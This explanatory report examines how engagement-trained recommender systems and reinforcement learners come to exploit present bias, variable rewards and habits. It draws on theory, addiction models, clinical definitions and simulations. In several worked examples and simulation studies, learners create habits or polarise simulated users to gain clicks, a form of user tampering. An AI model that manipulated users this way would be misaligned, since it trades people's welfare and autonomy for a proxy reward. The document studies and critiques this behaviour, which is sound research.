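# How learned engagement objectives exploit cognitive biases and addiction-related vulnerabilities

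## Engagement objectives and the human weaknesses they can reach

An engagement objective is a training target built from what users do, such as clicks, watch time, return visits, message counts and thumbs-up. Companies use such targets to train many of the systems that rank social media feeds, time notifications and tune games, and some have used them to train chatbots. Behaviour is easy to record and usually indicates something about what people like. But people also click, watch and come back out of impatience, a desire for approval, or a habit they have tried to drop. A system rewarded for the behaviour can gain from these motives as readily as from good service, without anyone programming it to look for them. It exploits a vulnerability when it gains reward through a weakness in how a person makes choices, against what that person would endorse on reflection.

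### How a feed learns from watch time

The operator of a short-video feed might score it by the minutes people watch. Each time a viewer finishes a video or swipes it away, the system picks another. The *state* is what the system has on record at that moment (viewing history, the hour, the length of the session so far). The *action* is the video it shows, and the *reward* is the minutes watched. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which the system tries actions, receives rewards and shifts its policy towards the actions that bring more reward.

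Michel and Gandon (2024), in *Pay Attention*, describe the same cycle as a self-reinforcing loop in which the platform selects content, records the reaction, and uses it to make the next selection. They point out that the record is skewed because the interface offers only a few ways to react. Viewers can like, share or keep watching, but they can't report that they wish they had stopped earlier. A viewer absorbed in a good film and a viewer who cannot put the phone down may therefore produce the same data.

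How far ahead the system counts reward is its *horizon*. Engineers usually set it with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and train the policy to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present action and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards after it. With γ = 0 the learner is myopic and only the next response counts. With γ = 0.99, a minute watched a hundred videos from now still counts for about a third of a minute watched now.

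Feeds differ in how much of this machinery they use. The simplest use a predictor fitted to past logs to estimate how long the viewer will watch each candidate video, then show the one with the highest estimate. A *bandit* adds trial and error by occasionally showing a video with an uncertain payoff, so it can discover something effective that the old logs never contained. Only full reinforcement learning also accounts for how showing a video affects the viewer's later states.

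Suppose a nature clip holds a viewer for four minutes, after which he closes the app. A clip of a quarrel holds him for only two, but leaves him agitated enough to watch five more clips of two minutes each. A predictor or a bandit with good estimates shows the nature clip, since four is more than two. A full RL system with γ = 0.9 values the quarrel at about 9.4 minutes and shows that instead. The same arithmetic can favour the viewer, as when a satisfying programme earns little tonight and brings him back for years. But it also makes room for *user tampering*, which means raising future reward by changing the user's preferences or state instead of serving them as they are. Weaknesses that viewers already have are within reach of a myopic learner too, because they show up in the very next response. (The formal argument about these incentives belongs to the theory.)

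The system can exploit a bias without having any concept of it. Michel and Gandon stress that the algorithm finds features of content that increase engagement, and that a psychologist might later recognise a bias behind them. For example, a model may learn to favour a certain kind of thumbnail for certain viewers after midnight, though nothing in it is labelled "poor impulse control when tired". This makes exploitation hard to identify from the code, so someone has to study what the system recommends and to whom.

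### Instincts

According to the Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, human attention evolved to favor signals of novelty, reward and social relevance, and the brain interrupts what it is doing to check them. For example, when a couple in a restaurant starts to argue, people at other tables go quiet and listen without deciding to. This tendency served people well when such signals were scarce and mostly real. Notifications are signals of the same type, but they cost almost nothing to send.

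Instincts also respond to exaggerated versions of the things they evolved for, which biologists call supernormal stimuli. For example, a taste for sugar and fat was useful when both were hard to find, but a snack can now contain more of them than anything in nature. Scientific American's *Social Media Is Junk Food for Information Foragers* extends the comparison to an evolved craving for information. The analogy is reasonable, but it doesn't specify which kinds of content correspond to sugar.

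Northwestern University's *Social media algorithms exploit how humans learn from their peers* (2023) summarises a 2023 review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* by William Brady, a social psychologist at Northwestern, and his colleagues. They argue that people learn a great deal by watching others and, since they cannot watch everyone, favour information that is prestigious, in-group, moral or emotional (PRIME).

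There are reasons for each preference. Copying successful people saves learners from having to find everything out alone. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* explains that success can be luck and that beginners struggle to judge skill, so learners also go by whom others respect and copy. Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020), in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, tested this idea in an online learning task and found support for its main predictions. Information from one's own group teaches the norms that let its members get along. Moral information shows who is breaking the rules, and punishing rule-breakers keeps a community cooperating. Emotional information is often negative, and for most of human history missing a threat did more harm than reacting to a false alarm.

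According to Kellogg Insight's *Socialized by social media*, these shortcuts work best when PRIME information is rare and also diagnostic, meaning that people who look successful really are and acts that look wicked really are. Ranking by engagement makes PRIME content common because people attend to it, and less diagnostic because users who want an audience learn to manufacture it. For example, an aspiring influencer can spend $64 an hour to rent a photo studio that looks like the inside of a private jet. Brady calls the mismatch between the purpose of social learning and what the ranking rewards *functional misalignment*.

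In Scientific American's *Social Media Algorithms Warp How People Learn from Each Other*, Brady describes this research as being in its infancy. He reports that some studies show algorithms amplifying PRIME content, while experiments on whether Meta's news feed increases polarisation have had mixed results. Michel and Gandon caution that although anger and fear catch attention well, it is unclear whether they produce more engagement, and in some studies people shared positive material more. A learning algorithm will drift towards whatever its own users respond to, which may not be outrage.

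### Biases

*BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) defines a cognitive bias as a systematic departure from rationality in how people process, interpret or recall information. Researchers have catalogued about 200 since the 1950s but don't agree on where they come from, and the mental shortcuts behind them often work well. Three of these biases matter most for engagement.

*Present bias* is the tendency to give immediate rewards more weight than one's own considered plans would give them. For example, a viewer intends to be asleep by eleven. On some scale of enjoyment, one more episode is worth 6 to her, and tomorrow's tiredness counts as 10 against it. A standard model of the bias halves the weight she gives to anything that isn't happening right now. At dinner, both the episode and the tiredness are in the future, so she compares 3 with 5 and plans to go to bed. At eleven, the episode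 is immediate, so she compares 6 with 5 and watches, even though her tastes haven't changed. A system that offers the episode at eleven gets the watch time, but its log doesn't include her earlier plan to go to bed.

*Loss aversion* is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. When an app displays a 90-day streak, a user who skips a day loses the streak. People also tend to leave things as they are, so *defaults* influence what they do. When one video starts automatically after another, viewers keep watching unless they decide to stop.

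Sellers have long used biases, and Gulati and colleagues cite casinos, advertising and addictive apps as examples. In 2022, they still considered it an open question whether a learning system could do the same. They asked, for instance, whether AI systems could learn to place decoys (deliberately worse options that make another option look good). They also asked whether knowledge of a bias could serve the user, by cutting time on a platform while raising satisfaction. The training target determines whether a system uses a bias for or against the user.

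### Limits of self-control

Someone waiting for a lift takes out a phone, opens an app, sees nothing new, puts the phone away, and does it again a minute later. This is a habit, an action that a cue triggers with little thought. The cue may be a buzz, a red badge, or a dull moment.

Unpredictable rewards make such habits stronger. Under a *variable reward schedule*, an action is rewarded only some of the time, with no pattern the person can learn. Slot machines work this way, as does pulling down a screen to refresh it. Someone used to a reward every time would take one failure as a sign that the rewards had stopped, but someone used to failing most of the time learns very little from ten failures in a row and carries on. The Centre for Future Generations counts irregularly timed notifications, and feeds in which good items appear unpredictably, as variable reward schedules. It adds that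 infinite scroll and autoplay remove the natural stopping points at which a person might reconsider. But a feed can be unpredictable without anyone having planned it, because some videos are better than others.

Neuroscientists also distinguish *wanting* a reward, the pull towards it, from *liking* it, the pleasure of having it. A person can keep seeking something after they have stopped enjoying it, and an engagement signal records the seeking whether or not they enjoy it. Popular accounts often support this point with the finding that new information activates the same brain circuits as food or money. This is weak evidence of compulsion, because ordinary meals activate those circuits too.

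The result may be a *self-control problem*, a gap between how much a person uses something and how much they want to use it. *Compulsive use* is more serious and continues despite attempts to stop or despite harm. Everyone has these limits to some degree, so the Centre for Future Generations describes vulnerability as a gradient. Adolescents are more vulnerable because they are more sensitive to reward and peer judgement while the brain circuits that control impulses are still maturing. Mental illness, isolation or a personal crisis can also make an adult more vulnerable.

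### What medicine recognises

Compulsive use is not in itself a diagnosis, and neither is "social media addiction". One of the two manuals clinicians use is the World Health Organization (WHO)'s International Classification of Diseases, now in its eleventh revision (ICD-11). Its 2025 text, which Find-A-Code's *Disorders due to addictive behaviours* reproduces, names two such disorders, gambling disorder and gaming disorder, and includes residual codes for other cases. Some researchers think problematic use of social networks could fit a residual code, but it is not a named diagnosis.

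WHO's *Addictive behaviours* (2020) lists three features of gaming disorder: impaired control over gaming, increasing priority given to gaming over other interests and daily activities, and continuation or escalation of gaming despite negative consequences. The pattern must cause significant impairment in a person's life and would normally have lasted at least 12 months.

The current edition of the American Psychiatric Association's Diagnostic and Statistical Manual, DSM-5-TR (2022), is narrower and includes gambling disorder as its only behavioural addiction. The association's *Gaming and Mental Health* (May 2026) confirmed that internet gaming disorder remains among the conditions for further research. Its *Technology Addictions* describes social media addiction to the public but notes that the manual does not include it.

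This may change, as the association reportedly plans to thoroughly overhaul the manual (Christensen, 2026, *Radical changes could be coming to 'psychiatry's bible'*). In Live Science's *What counts as an addiction*, Mark Griffiths, who has studied behavioural addictions for four decades, says that gaming disorder will certainly enter the next edition but social media addiction probably will not, because most of the research on it is relatively low quality. But the psychiatrist Nathan Carroll, in the same article, considers the evidence for social media addiction good.

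The dispute is partly about how to define addiction. Griffiths requires six signs, including tolerance (needing more for the same effect) and using the activity to change one's mood. The Global Clinical Practice Network, an international body of clinicians linked to WHO, reports that experts agree neither should count towards gaming disorder, because ICD-11 sets a high threshold to avoid treating intensive but healthy play as illness. Studies that use different checklists therefore classify different people as "addicted".

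People may be harmed even if there is no diagnosis for that harm. A diagnosis would not show that an algorithm was the cause, since gambling disorder was in the diagnostic manuals long before anyone trained a recommender system.

### Designed, learned and endorsed

Public debate about addictive technology tends not to distinguish between features people built, patterns a learning algorithm found, and pastimes people simply enjoy.

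Infinite scroll is a feature designed by people, and it would still be there if the feed showed its items in random order. Michel and Gandon class it with autoplay and pull-to-refresh, and treat separately what recommendation algorithms learn from behavioural data, such as an advantage for content about conflict, fear or sex. Holding the interface fixed and changing the training target is a practical way to tell the two apart. If the troubling pattern goes away, the learned system was producing it. In practice the two interact, since autoplay inflates the watch time that the ranking system learns from. Intent is a poor guide because there may be none behind a learned pattern. California's legal definition of a dark pattern, an interface that substantially subverts or impairs a user's choice, suits learned systems because it makes the company's intent a factor to consider but not the deciding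 one.

Heavy use can be harmless. *Is Social Media Misuse A Bad Habit or Harmful Addiction?* observes that a person with nothing else to do on a Saturday may scroll for eight hours without harm. The American Psychiatric Association likewise gives no number of hours as problematic: a child who plays for two or three hours a night, gets good grades and sees friends may be fine, while another child who plays for as long loses time for schoolwork and sleep. The difference is whether the use does damage and whether the person would choose it on reflection, and usage logs alone can't establish either.

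The case against engagement objectives thus rests on four claims: people have these kinds of weaknesses, a learner rewarded for engagement can find them, the systems that companies have deployed do find them, and this causes harm. Decades of psychology research support the first claim. The other three each need separate evidence, because a learner that can exploit a weakness in a simulation may not do so on a real platform, and one that does may do nothing worse than keep its users up late.

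## Theory: why a learner rewarded for engagement would exploit weaknesses

The idea that a ranking system could find human weaknesses by itself began as an analogy with games. In *Unknowable Manipulators*, Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter (2017) describe a social network's "curator algorithm" as a reinforcement learner that works from a rough estimate of the user's state of mind and is rewarded for revenue, or for a proxy such as time on the site. They compare it with a program that learned to play the Atari game Boxing. The program learned to trap its opponent in a corner, without being told that it could, because trapping won the game. They argue that a learner rewarded for engagement could find similar faults in human behaviour. One possible example is people's tendency to persist when rewards are unpredictable.

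Large networks have the three things this argument requires: a detailed record of each user, a policy flexible enough to represent strategies no engineer would think of, and a quick way to measure the effect of each choice.

Albanie and colleagues illustrate how far such strategies might go with the example of a bar owner who wants to sell more drinks. He can ask customers to buy another round, or put up posters of people enjoying themselves. He can also hand out free salty snacks, and few customers will realize that the snacks are making them thirsty. In a feed, the equivalent of the poster is an advertisement for an energy drink, shown to a tired student just before her exams. The equivalent of the salty snacks is a run of content that keeps her up late, so that she is tired enough to want the drink.

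The analogy is weaker for the salted snacks than for simpler tricks. The Boxing program played the same opponent repeatedly, whereas users differ, change their minds and leave. To discover that lost sleep sells energy drinks, a learner would have to connect one night's videos with a purchase days later, despite everything else that happened in between. A weakness that produces a click within seconds is much easier to find. Albanie and colleagues' real example is of this easier kind. During the 2016 US presidential election, several companies found by trial and error that fake political stories attracted clicks, so they produced as many as they could. People ran that search, but they used little more than click counts, which an algorithm also has.

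The user is learning as well as the system. Entertainment can increase demand for itself, whereas a search engine that answers a question well reduces the user's need to search. A viewer left wanting another video learns to come back, and the system learns from her return to show more videos like it. For example, if someone uses an app heavily during a bad week, the feed may adapt to her behavior that week, and the habit may continue after the week is over. But boredom, work and other people counteract this loop, so it won't necessarily keep escalating.

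### A worked example

In a small example, such a user is either in control (C) or in a habit (H) at any moment, and the learner can show useful or teasing content in the feed.

| | User in control (C) | User in a habit (H) |
|---|---|---|
| Useful content | 10 minutes; stays in C | 10 minutes; returns to C |
| Teasing content | 8 minutes; moves to H half the time | 20 minutes; stays in H |

A myopic learner compares only minutes. It shows useful content to a user in C, which yields 10 minutes rather than 8, and teases a user in H, which yields 20 minutes rather than 10. It therefore never gives anyone the habit, but it keeps anyone who arrives with the habit from losing it.

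A learner with discount factor γ also counts the minutes that come later. Write V(C) and V(H) for the total discounted minutes it can expect from each state. Nothing earns more than 20 minutes, and teasing a user in H keeps him there, so

V(H) = 20 + γ·20 + γ²·20 + … = 20/(1 − γ).

If the learner teases in C as well, it gets 8 minutes now and then has an even chance of finding the user in either state:

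V(C) = 8 + γ[½V(C) + ½V(H)].

Substituting V(H) and solving gives

V(C) = (8 + 2γ) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ/2)].

Showing useful content forever to a user in C earns 10/(1 − γ) minutes. Teasing earns more when 8 + 2γ > 10 − 5γ, or γ > 2/7 (about 0.29). With γ = 0.9, teasing earns about 178 minutes and useful content earns 100.

The reason is that teasing a user in C loses a few minutes at first but produces a lasting gain. Each attempt loses 2 minutes, and moving him to H takes two attempts on average, so the learner loses about 4 minutes creating the habit. It then gains 10 extra minutes on every item. A discount factor of 2/7 is also very short-sighted, since a minute two items ahead counts for only about a twelfth of a minute now. A learner therefore needs to give very little weight to anything beyond the next item for creating the habit to be worthwhile.

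In this example, a learner with a short horizon exploits an existing weakness, and one with a longer horizon also creates one. But suppose that something outside the app, such as a breakup or a spell of insomnia, moves a user from C to H once every hundred items on average. The myopic learner then keeps him there, because it never shows the useful content that would release him, so given enough time every user ends up in H under either learner.

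Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version of the long-horizon result in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their setting, a person can have one of two sets of preferences, and the system can irreversibly move the person from the first to the second. If the average reward after the move is higher than the best average without it, a system that optimizes over a long enough horizon will make the move. The theorem gives a formal reason to expect *user tampering*, which researchers had already studied in simulations.

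A longer horizon can also remove an incentive. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, clickbait gets more engagement at first but makes users trust the recommendations less. A myopic system shows it every time, while a system that counts the later losses does not. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people, because a short one leaves out the long-term costs of influence and a long one makes slow kinds of influence possible and worthwhile.

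### When more engagement means less welfare

The two-state example counts minutes but not their value to the user. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model both in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They assume a platform that wants only to make its users happy but can observe only their behavior.

In the model, each user consists of two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and gets value from the content. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, it gets no more value from that session. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. With probability *p*, the item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next one before the reflective self can decide whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the *moreishness* of the content, a word usually used for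 snacks such as crisps.

A session therefore has two parts. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average. The second lasts for as long as the impulsive self keeps going, which adds p/(1 − p) items. If each item in the first part is worth v on average, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere, then

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

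average welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Moreishness lengthens the session and lowers welfare, because the user gives up W for each extra item and gets nothing back. If welfare would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app.

Suppose the reflective self wants ten items on average (q = 0.9), each item is worth 1.5, and the time it takes would be worth 1 elsewhere. The platform gradually makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

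| Moreishness (p) | Average items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 | 0 |

The platform sees engagement rise steadily from 10 to 15 and then collapse as the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey", and suggest it explains why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users. They also prove that when only moreishness varies, engagement peaks exactly where the user gets nothing out of the app.

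The platform could also have reached 14 items by making its content interesting for longer. The reflective self would then have wanted 14 items instead of 10, and welfare would have risen to 7. A controlled trial that compares session lengths would show the same increase in both cases, although users are much better off in one and much worse off in the other.

Moreishness isn't always bad, since content that is hard to put down is often better as well. Suppose the value of an item in the same example rises from 1.5 to 1.5 + 0.4p. Welfare then rises with engagement until it peaks at p = 0.5, where it is 6 instead of 5. A platform that maximises engagement goes past this point to about p = 0.9, where welfare is back to zero.

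Kleinberg and colleagues show that the most engaging content can be worse than the best content for only two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may take longer and be worth less per item, like a series of instructional videos when one short video would do. The second problem can affect even someone with perfect self-control. If nothing on the platform is very moreish and everything is worth about the same, maximising engagement is close to the best the platform can do for its users. Whether engagement objectives do harm therefore depends on the content available, so finding out requires measuring that content.

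### Platforms that compete

Kleinberg and colleagues leave out profit, but other economists have studied platforms that seek attention for its own sake. In *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim let each platform choose how addictive to make its service. A more addictive service gives people less benefit from joining but makes each further minute more tempting once they have joined. A platform with no rivals has to limit how addictive it is so that people will still join. Competition can hurt users rather than help them, because when attention is scarce, each platform has a reason to become more addictive to take minutes from the others. Ichihashi and Kim find that a cap on use can make services less addictive, since there is less attention to win, and that charging a price can have the same effect.

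Acemoglu and colleagues, in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, study a different weakness. The users in their model have no trouble with self-control but are slow to learn how good a product is, and some products are "glossy", meaning they look better than they are. A platform with enough data can predict which products will look glossy to its users. If the gloss wears off quickly, the platform profits more from offering good products, and its data help everyone. If the gloss lasts, the platform profits from offering low-quality glossy products, and a larger catalogue gives it more of them to choose from.

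Both models are theoretical and assume the platform works out its best strategy, so neither tests whether a learning algorithm would find that strategy from data. But they suggest that market pressure wouldn't automatically correct an algorithm that found it.

### Why drugs are a special case

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user's tastes stay the same however much he watches. This differs from addiction in the usual sense, where taking a drug changes how the user will respond to it later.

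*Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021) sorts the formal models of this change into three groups. In economic models, using a drug leads the user to overvalue it. In homeostatic models, the drug shifts the level that the body treats as normal, so the person needs the drug to reach that level. In reinforcement learning models, the drug corrupts how the brain learns what is worth seeking. The habit state in the worked example is compatible with any of the three, because it describes the user's behavior without explaining its cause.

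The best-known model of the last kind is by Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*. It starts from the theory that the brain predicts how much reward each situation will lead to and corrects the prediction when it is wrong. Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write the *prediction error* as

δ = γ[R + V(new)] − V(old),

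where R is the reward, V(old) is the value predicted before it arrived, and V(new) is the value of the situation the person is now in. The brain then adds a fraction of δ to V(old). Redish's model takes the chemical messenger dopamine to carry this error signal.

For example, suppose a reward is worth 10 and leads to nothing further, there is no discounting, and the brain corrects a tenth of each error. The first reward is a complete surprise, so the error is 10 and the prediction rises to 1. The next error is 9 and the prediction rises to 1.9. Eventually the prediction settles at 10, the error disappears and learning stops.

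Cocaine raises dopamine directly, whatever the person was expecting. Redish models this by adding an amount D that no prediction can cancel, so the prediction error never falls below D. If D is 2, every dose adds at least 0.2 to the predicted value of the situation that led to it. That value passes 10 after a few dozen doses and keeps rising for as long as the person takes the drug, so he learns to choose the drug over things that are better for him.

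A video has no such chemical shortcut, and the brain processes it like other natural rewards. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* describes how the dopamine response to a natural reward shrinks as the reward becomes predictable and moves to the cue that predicts it. This shift explains why a notification sound can become exciting, but it doesn't make the app's value rise forever.

Unpredictable rewards don't close this gap. Suppose one refresh in four brings something worth 8 and the others bring nothing. The prediction settles at 2, so a good refresh produces an error of +6 and a bad one an error of −2, which average to zero over many refreshes. The continuing surprises may help explain why people keep checking, but they don't raise the value. For that, a feed would have to keep improving faster than its user's expectations.

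Redish's model is also contested as an account of drugs. According to *Disordered gambling*, a review of research on gambling as an addiction, recordings from animals that took cocaine show the predicted dopamine response to both the cue and the drug, but the results in humans are less clear. *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* still treats the persistent error as a leading hypothesis about why drug cues have such a strong effect. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* suggests that models of this kind may not match what people with addictions experience.

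*Disordered gambling* raises a further difficulty with the model, which seems to give drugs a unique power to create addiction. Clinicians recognise gambling disorder even though gambling involves no drug. So either the model is incomplete or gambling becomes compulsive by another route, and a feed might share that route. Feeds could therefore be addictive even though the drug analogy fails, but evidence about cocaine can't be used to show that they are.

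### Do choices reveal preferences?

Many economists would object to the whole argument because they think people show what they want by what they do. Someone who watches videos for three hours gives up whatever else he could have done in that time, but he gives up nothing by saying afterwards that he wishes he had read a book. An outsider who claims that he didn't really want the videos therefore needs a good reason to believe his words over his behaviour.

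Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a party guest who has absent-mindedly eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes the host will move it. People eat the crisps, but they also ask a friend to move the bowl, or they leave their phone in another room at night. When someone's choices conflict like this, the rule that choices reveal preferences gives no way to decide which choice to believe.

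The model assumes that the reflective self is right about what the person wants, which is open to challenge because people's plans can be too strict. A man who resolves to study Greek every evening and watches football instead may have understood himself better when he chose football than when he made the resolution. The reflective self is a better guide when the person wants the same thing before, during and after, and still wants it once he knows what he would be giving up.

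This makes the disagreement partly empirical. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms survey people after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. The platform could also ask people how long they would like to spend and compare that with how long they actually spend. The difference indicates moreishness, but reducing it to zero would be a poor goal because users who never open the app also have no regrets about it.

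### Do unhappy users leave?

A second objection is that exploiting users is bad for business. Users who feel worse will leave, so a company that wants their attention for years has good reason to treat them well.

Suppose, in the worked example, that each teasing item shown to a user in H carries some chance that he deletes the app for good. With γ = 0.9, the learner stops teasing him once that chance is above one in nine, and shows everyone useful content. With γ = 0.99 it stops at one in ninety-nine, because it gives future minutes more weight. The myopic learner never stops. The threat of leaving therefore protects users only if they really leave and the learner gives future minutes enough weight. If the chance of leaving is one in twenty, for example, the learner with γ = 0.9 teases everyone, including users in C.

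Another limit in Kleinberg and colleagues' model is that users leave when the app makes them worse off than not having it, so the platform can take away all of their benefit up to that point. This limit works only if users correctly predict how a session will go. If moreishness is 0.9, the earlier user who wants ten items on average, each worth 1.5, has an average session of 19 items and a welfare of −4. He would quit if he knew this. But if he believes moreishness is 0.5, he expects a gain of 4 each time he opens the app, so he keeps coming back and losing. Experience should eventually correct him, unless he blames each wasted evening on something else.

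Users also have reasons to stay other than enjoyment, such as friends or customers who are all on the same platform. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, a user who leaves may find that the rival is just as addictive, for the same competitive reason. The objection is most convincing for harms that users notice quickly and can easily escape, such as clickbait, and less convincing for harms like a slow loss of sleep.

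### Is it paternalist to call this exploitation?

Some people dislike the word "exploitation" because it seems to let critics judge other people's pleasures. Adults are free to waste their evenings, and a taste for celebrity gossip isn't a defect.

The definition used here avoids this by relying on what the user herself would endorse on reflection, however long she watches. It also doesn't require taking the decision away from her, since a feed can ask how long she wants to stay and help her keep to her answer. A platform can fairly be called paternalistic when it guesses what she would want on reflection and enforces the guess without asking her.

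The harder problem is that a system may change what its users endorse. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose feed can expose him to conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who then scores each further exposure at +100 and sincerely says he is happy with his feed. If the system adds up Bob's scores as they occur, the total is positive from the third exposure on, so the best policy is to convert him.

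What Bob would endorse depends on when someone asks him, so asking him doesn't settle this. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count, and find a fault in each. Counting only his final opinion leaves the system free to change that opinion, while counting only his original one may hold him to views he would have outgrown. For example, a therapy chatbot trained on a client's first preferences might keep encouraging the unhealthy thinking he came with. They also consider a strict rule that lets the system act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system at all, but in Bob's case the only policy that meets it is to do nothing.

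They add that the mathematics can't identify the bad cases, because the same numbers for Bob would also fit a story in which the influence seems desirable. Likewise, in the worked example, if H stood for a hard-won love of chess instead of a habit, a learner that sacrificed a few minutes to bring it about would be a good teacher.

The problem is often less severe in compulsive use than in Bob's case. A person who can't stop scrolling usually wants to avoid it beforehand, regrets it afterwards, and often wishes she could stop while she is doing it. Her behaviour conflicts with her judgement, but her judgement hasn't changed, so asking whether she endorses her use is a workable test. The test is much less reliable when a system has also changed her values or her picture of the world, as a chatbot might by praising her decisions for months. One can then ask whether she would approve of how she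 came to her present view if she knew about it, but people can't always answer this, and a system that has influenced her for long enough may have influenced that answer too.

### Can an algorithm exploit without intent?

A last objection is that the word "exploit" seems to imply a plan, and a ranking model doesn't have plans. Albanie and colleagues invite this objection by defining manipulation as deliberate influence and then arguing that it could arise without the operator intending it.

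Biologists talk about exploitation without assuming any plan. Some orchids have flowers that look and smell like a female wasp, and males pollinate them while trying to mate. Plants whose flowers happened to resemble a wasp slightly more left more descendants, so over many generations the flowers came to match what attracts males. Training shapes a policy in a similar way. If a weakness in users is a source of reward, training reinforces behavior that triggers it. In this sense, "exploitation" describes how the system gets its reward, and one can test for it by removing the weakness and seeing whether the reward disappears.

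The algorithm's lack of intent affects who can be blamed for the exploitation. A company can examine what its system has learned and choose a different objective. Until it does that examination, it can be accused of carelessness at most. If it finds the pattern and keeps the objective because the engagement numbers are good, the exploitation becomes intentional on the part of the people who made that decision.

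## Simulations: learners trained on artificial users

Training a system on real people to see whether it makes them worse off would be hard to justify, so researchers have mostly used artificial users, which are programs that click, rate or reply according to rules the researchers choose. The researchers know exactly what each artificial user prefers and can check whether a learner has changed it, which nobody can do with a real viewer. But they also wrote in any weakness the user has. A simulation can therefore show that a learner finds a weakness without being programmed to look for it, but not how many real people have that weakness.

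### Changing the audience instead of predicting it

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender that is scored on how well it predicts what users will click. The recommender can raise its score by making better predictions or by making its audience easier to predict. Both count equally toward the score, although most engineers would call the second cheating.

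One apparent safeguard is to make the learner myopic, so that it gains nothing from a change that pays off later. Krueger and colleagues checked how reliable this is with two small "unit tests", a programmer's term for a check on a single part of a program. In one of them, a learner with γ = 0 plays repeatedly against its own previous move, for these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
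| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting earns the learner half a point more in the current round, whatever it did in the last one. But cooperating raises the next round's reward by a full point, so a learner that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −½. Cooperating is like showing a viewer something slightly less engaging today to get more engagement tomorrow. A myopic learner should always defect, so a learner that cooperates fails the test.

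Learners with ordinary training passed. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop of *meta-learning*, which uses one learning algorithm to tune or select others. It ran many learners side by side and periodically replaced the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. Each learner still optimized only its score in the current round, yet in large populations the learners often cooperated. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to score well, and the outer loop copies it. The other unit test, a prediction task in which a worse guess now made later guesses easier, showed the same pattern.

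Nobody had changed the reward. A company does something similar by hand if it runs several versions of its ranking system for a month and keeps the one with the highest engagement. Even if each version optimises only for the next click, this selection favours whatever raised engagement over the whole month.

Some learners failed even without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each action's value, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs with γ = 0. Setting the horizon to zero therefore does not reliably prevent this failure.

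Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service. Its rules made users more interested in a topic each time they saw an article on it, so some change in their interests was inevitable. Users who liked the top article came back more often. With the outer loop, the recommender learned to predict clicks sooner and more accurately, and its users' interests changed faster and further. The outer loop increased this change only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, and reduced it among less accurate ones.

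As a remedy, they rotated the learners between copies of the environment, so that the later benefits of one learner's actions went to the next. This removed nearly all the failures in the unit tests but worked poorly in the simulated news service, which was still far simpler than a real one.

### Polarising users in order to please them

Kasirzadeh and Evans introduced the term *user tampering* in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2023; early version 2021). They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The system has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Her clicks depend on her interests, which are not in the record but which recommendations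 can also change.

A recommendation can therefore lead to reward directly, by winning a click, or indirectly, by changing the user's interests so that they click more later. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider user tampering learnable whenever a system could gain reward through its users' interests. To test whether a system actually does it, they propose comparing its policy with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' interests. If the two policies would make different recommendations in any situation, the actual policy exploits user tampering. This definition also includes welcome influence.

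In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a system recommends 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets a point for each click. The five simulated users range from strong left to strong right. The strong left user, for example, begins with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds. Seeing an article from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on research with real social media users, which found that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

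Under this rule, annoying people first can get more clicks. Suppose the strong left user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article, and each right-wing article he sees raises that chance by a tenth of its current value. Showing him 30 left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. Showing him seven right-wing articles and then 23 left-wing ones would get about 18, because the first seven would raise his chance to the limit.

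A Q-learning system learned this kind of strategy. With left-wing users, it spent about the first quarter of the session recommending centrist and left-wing articles, which let it identify the type of user. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them, and in the second half it recommended left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use this strategy on the centrist user, because its recommendations could not polarise him. The same three phases appeared with users it had not been trained on.

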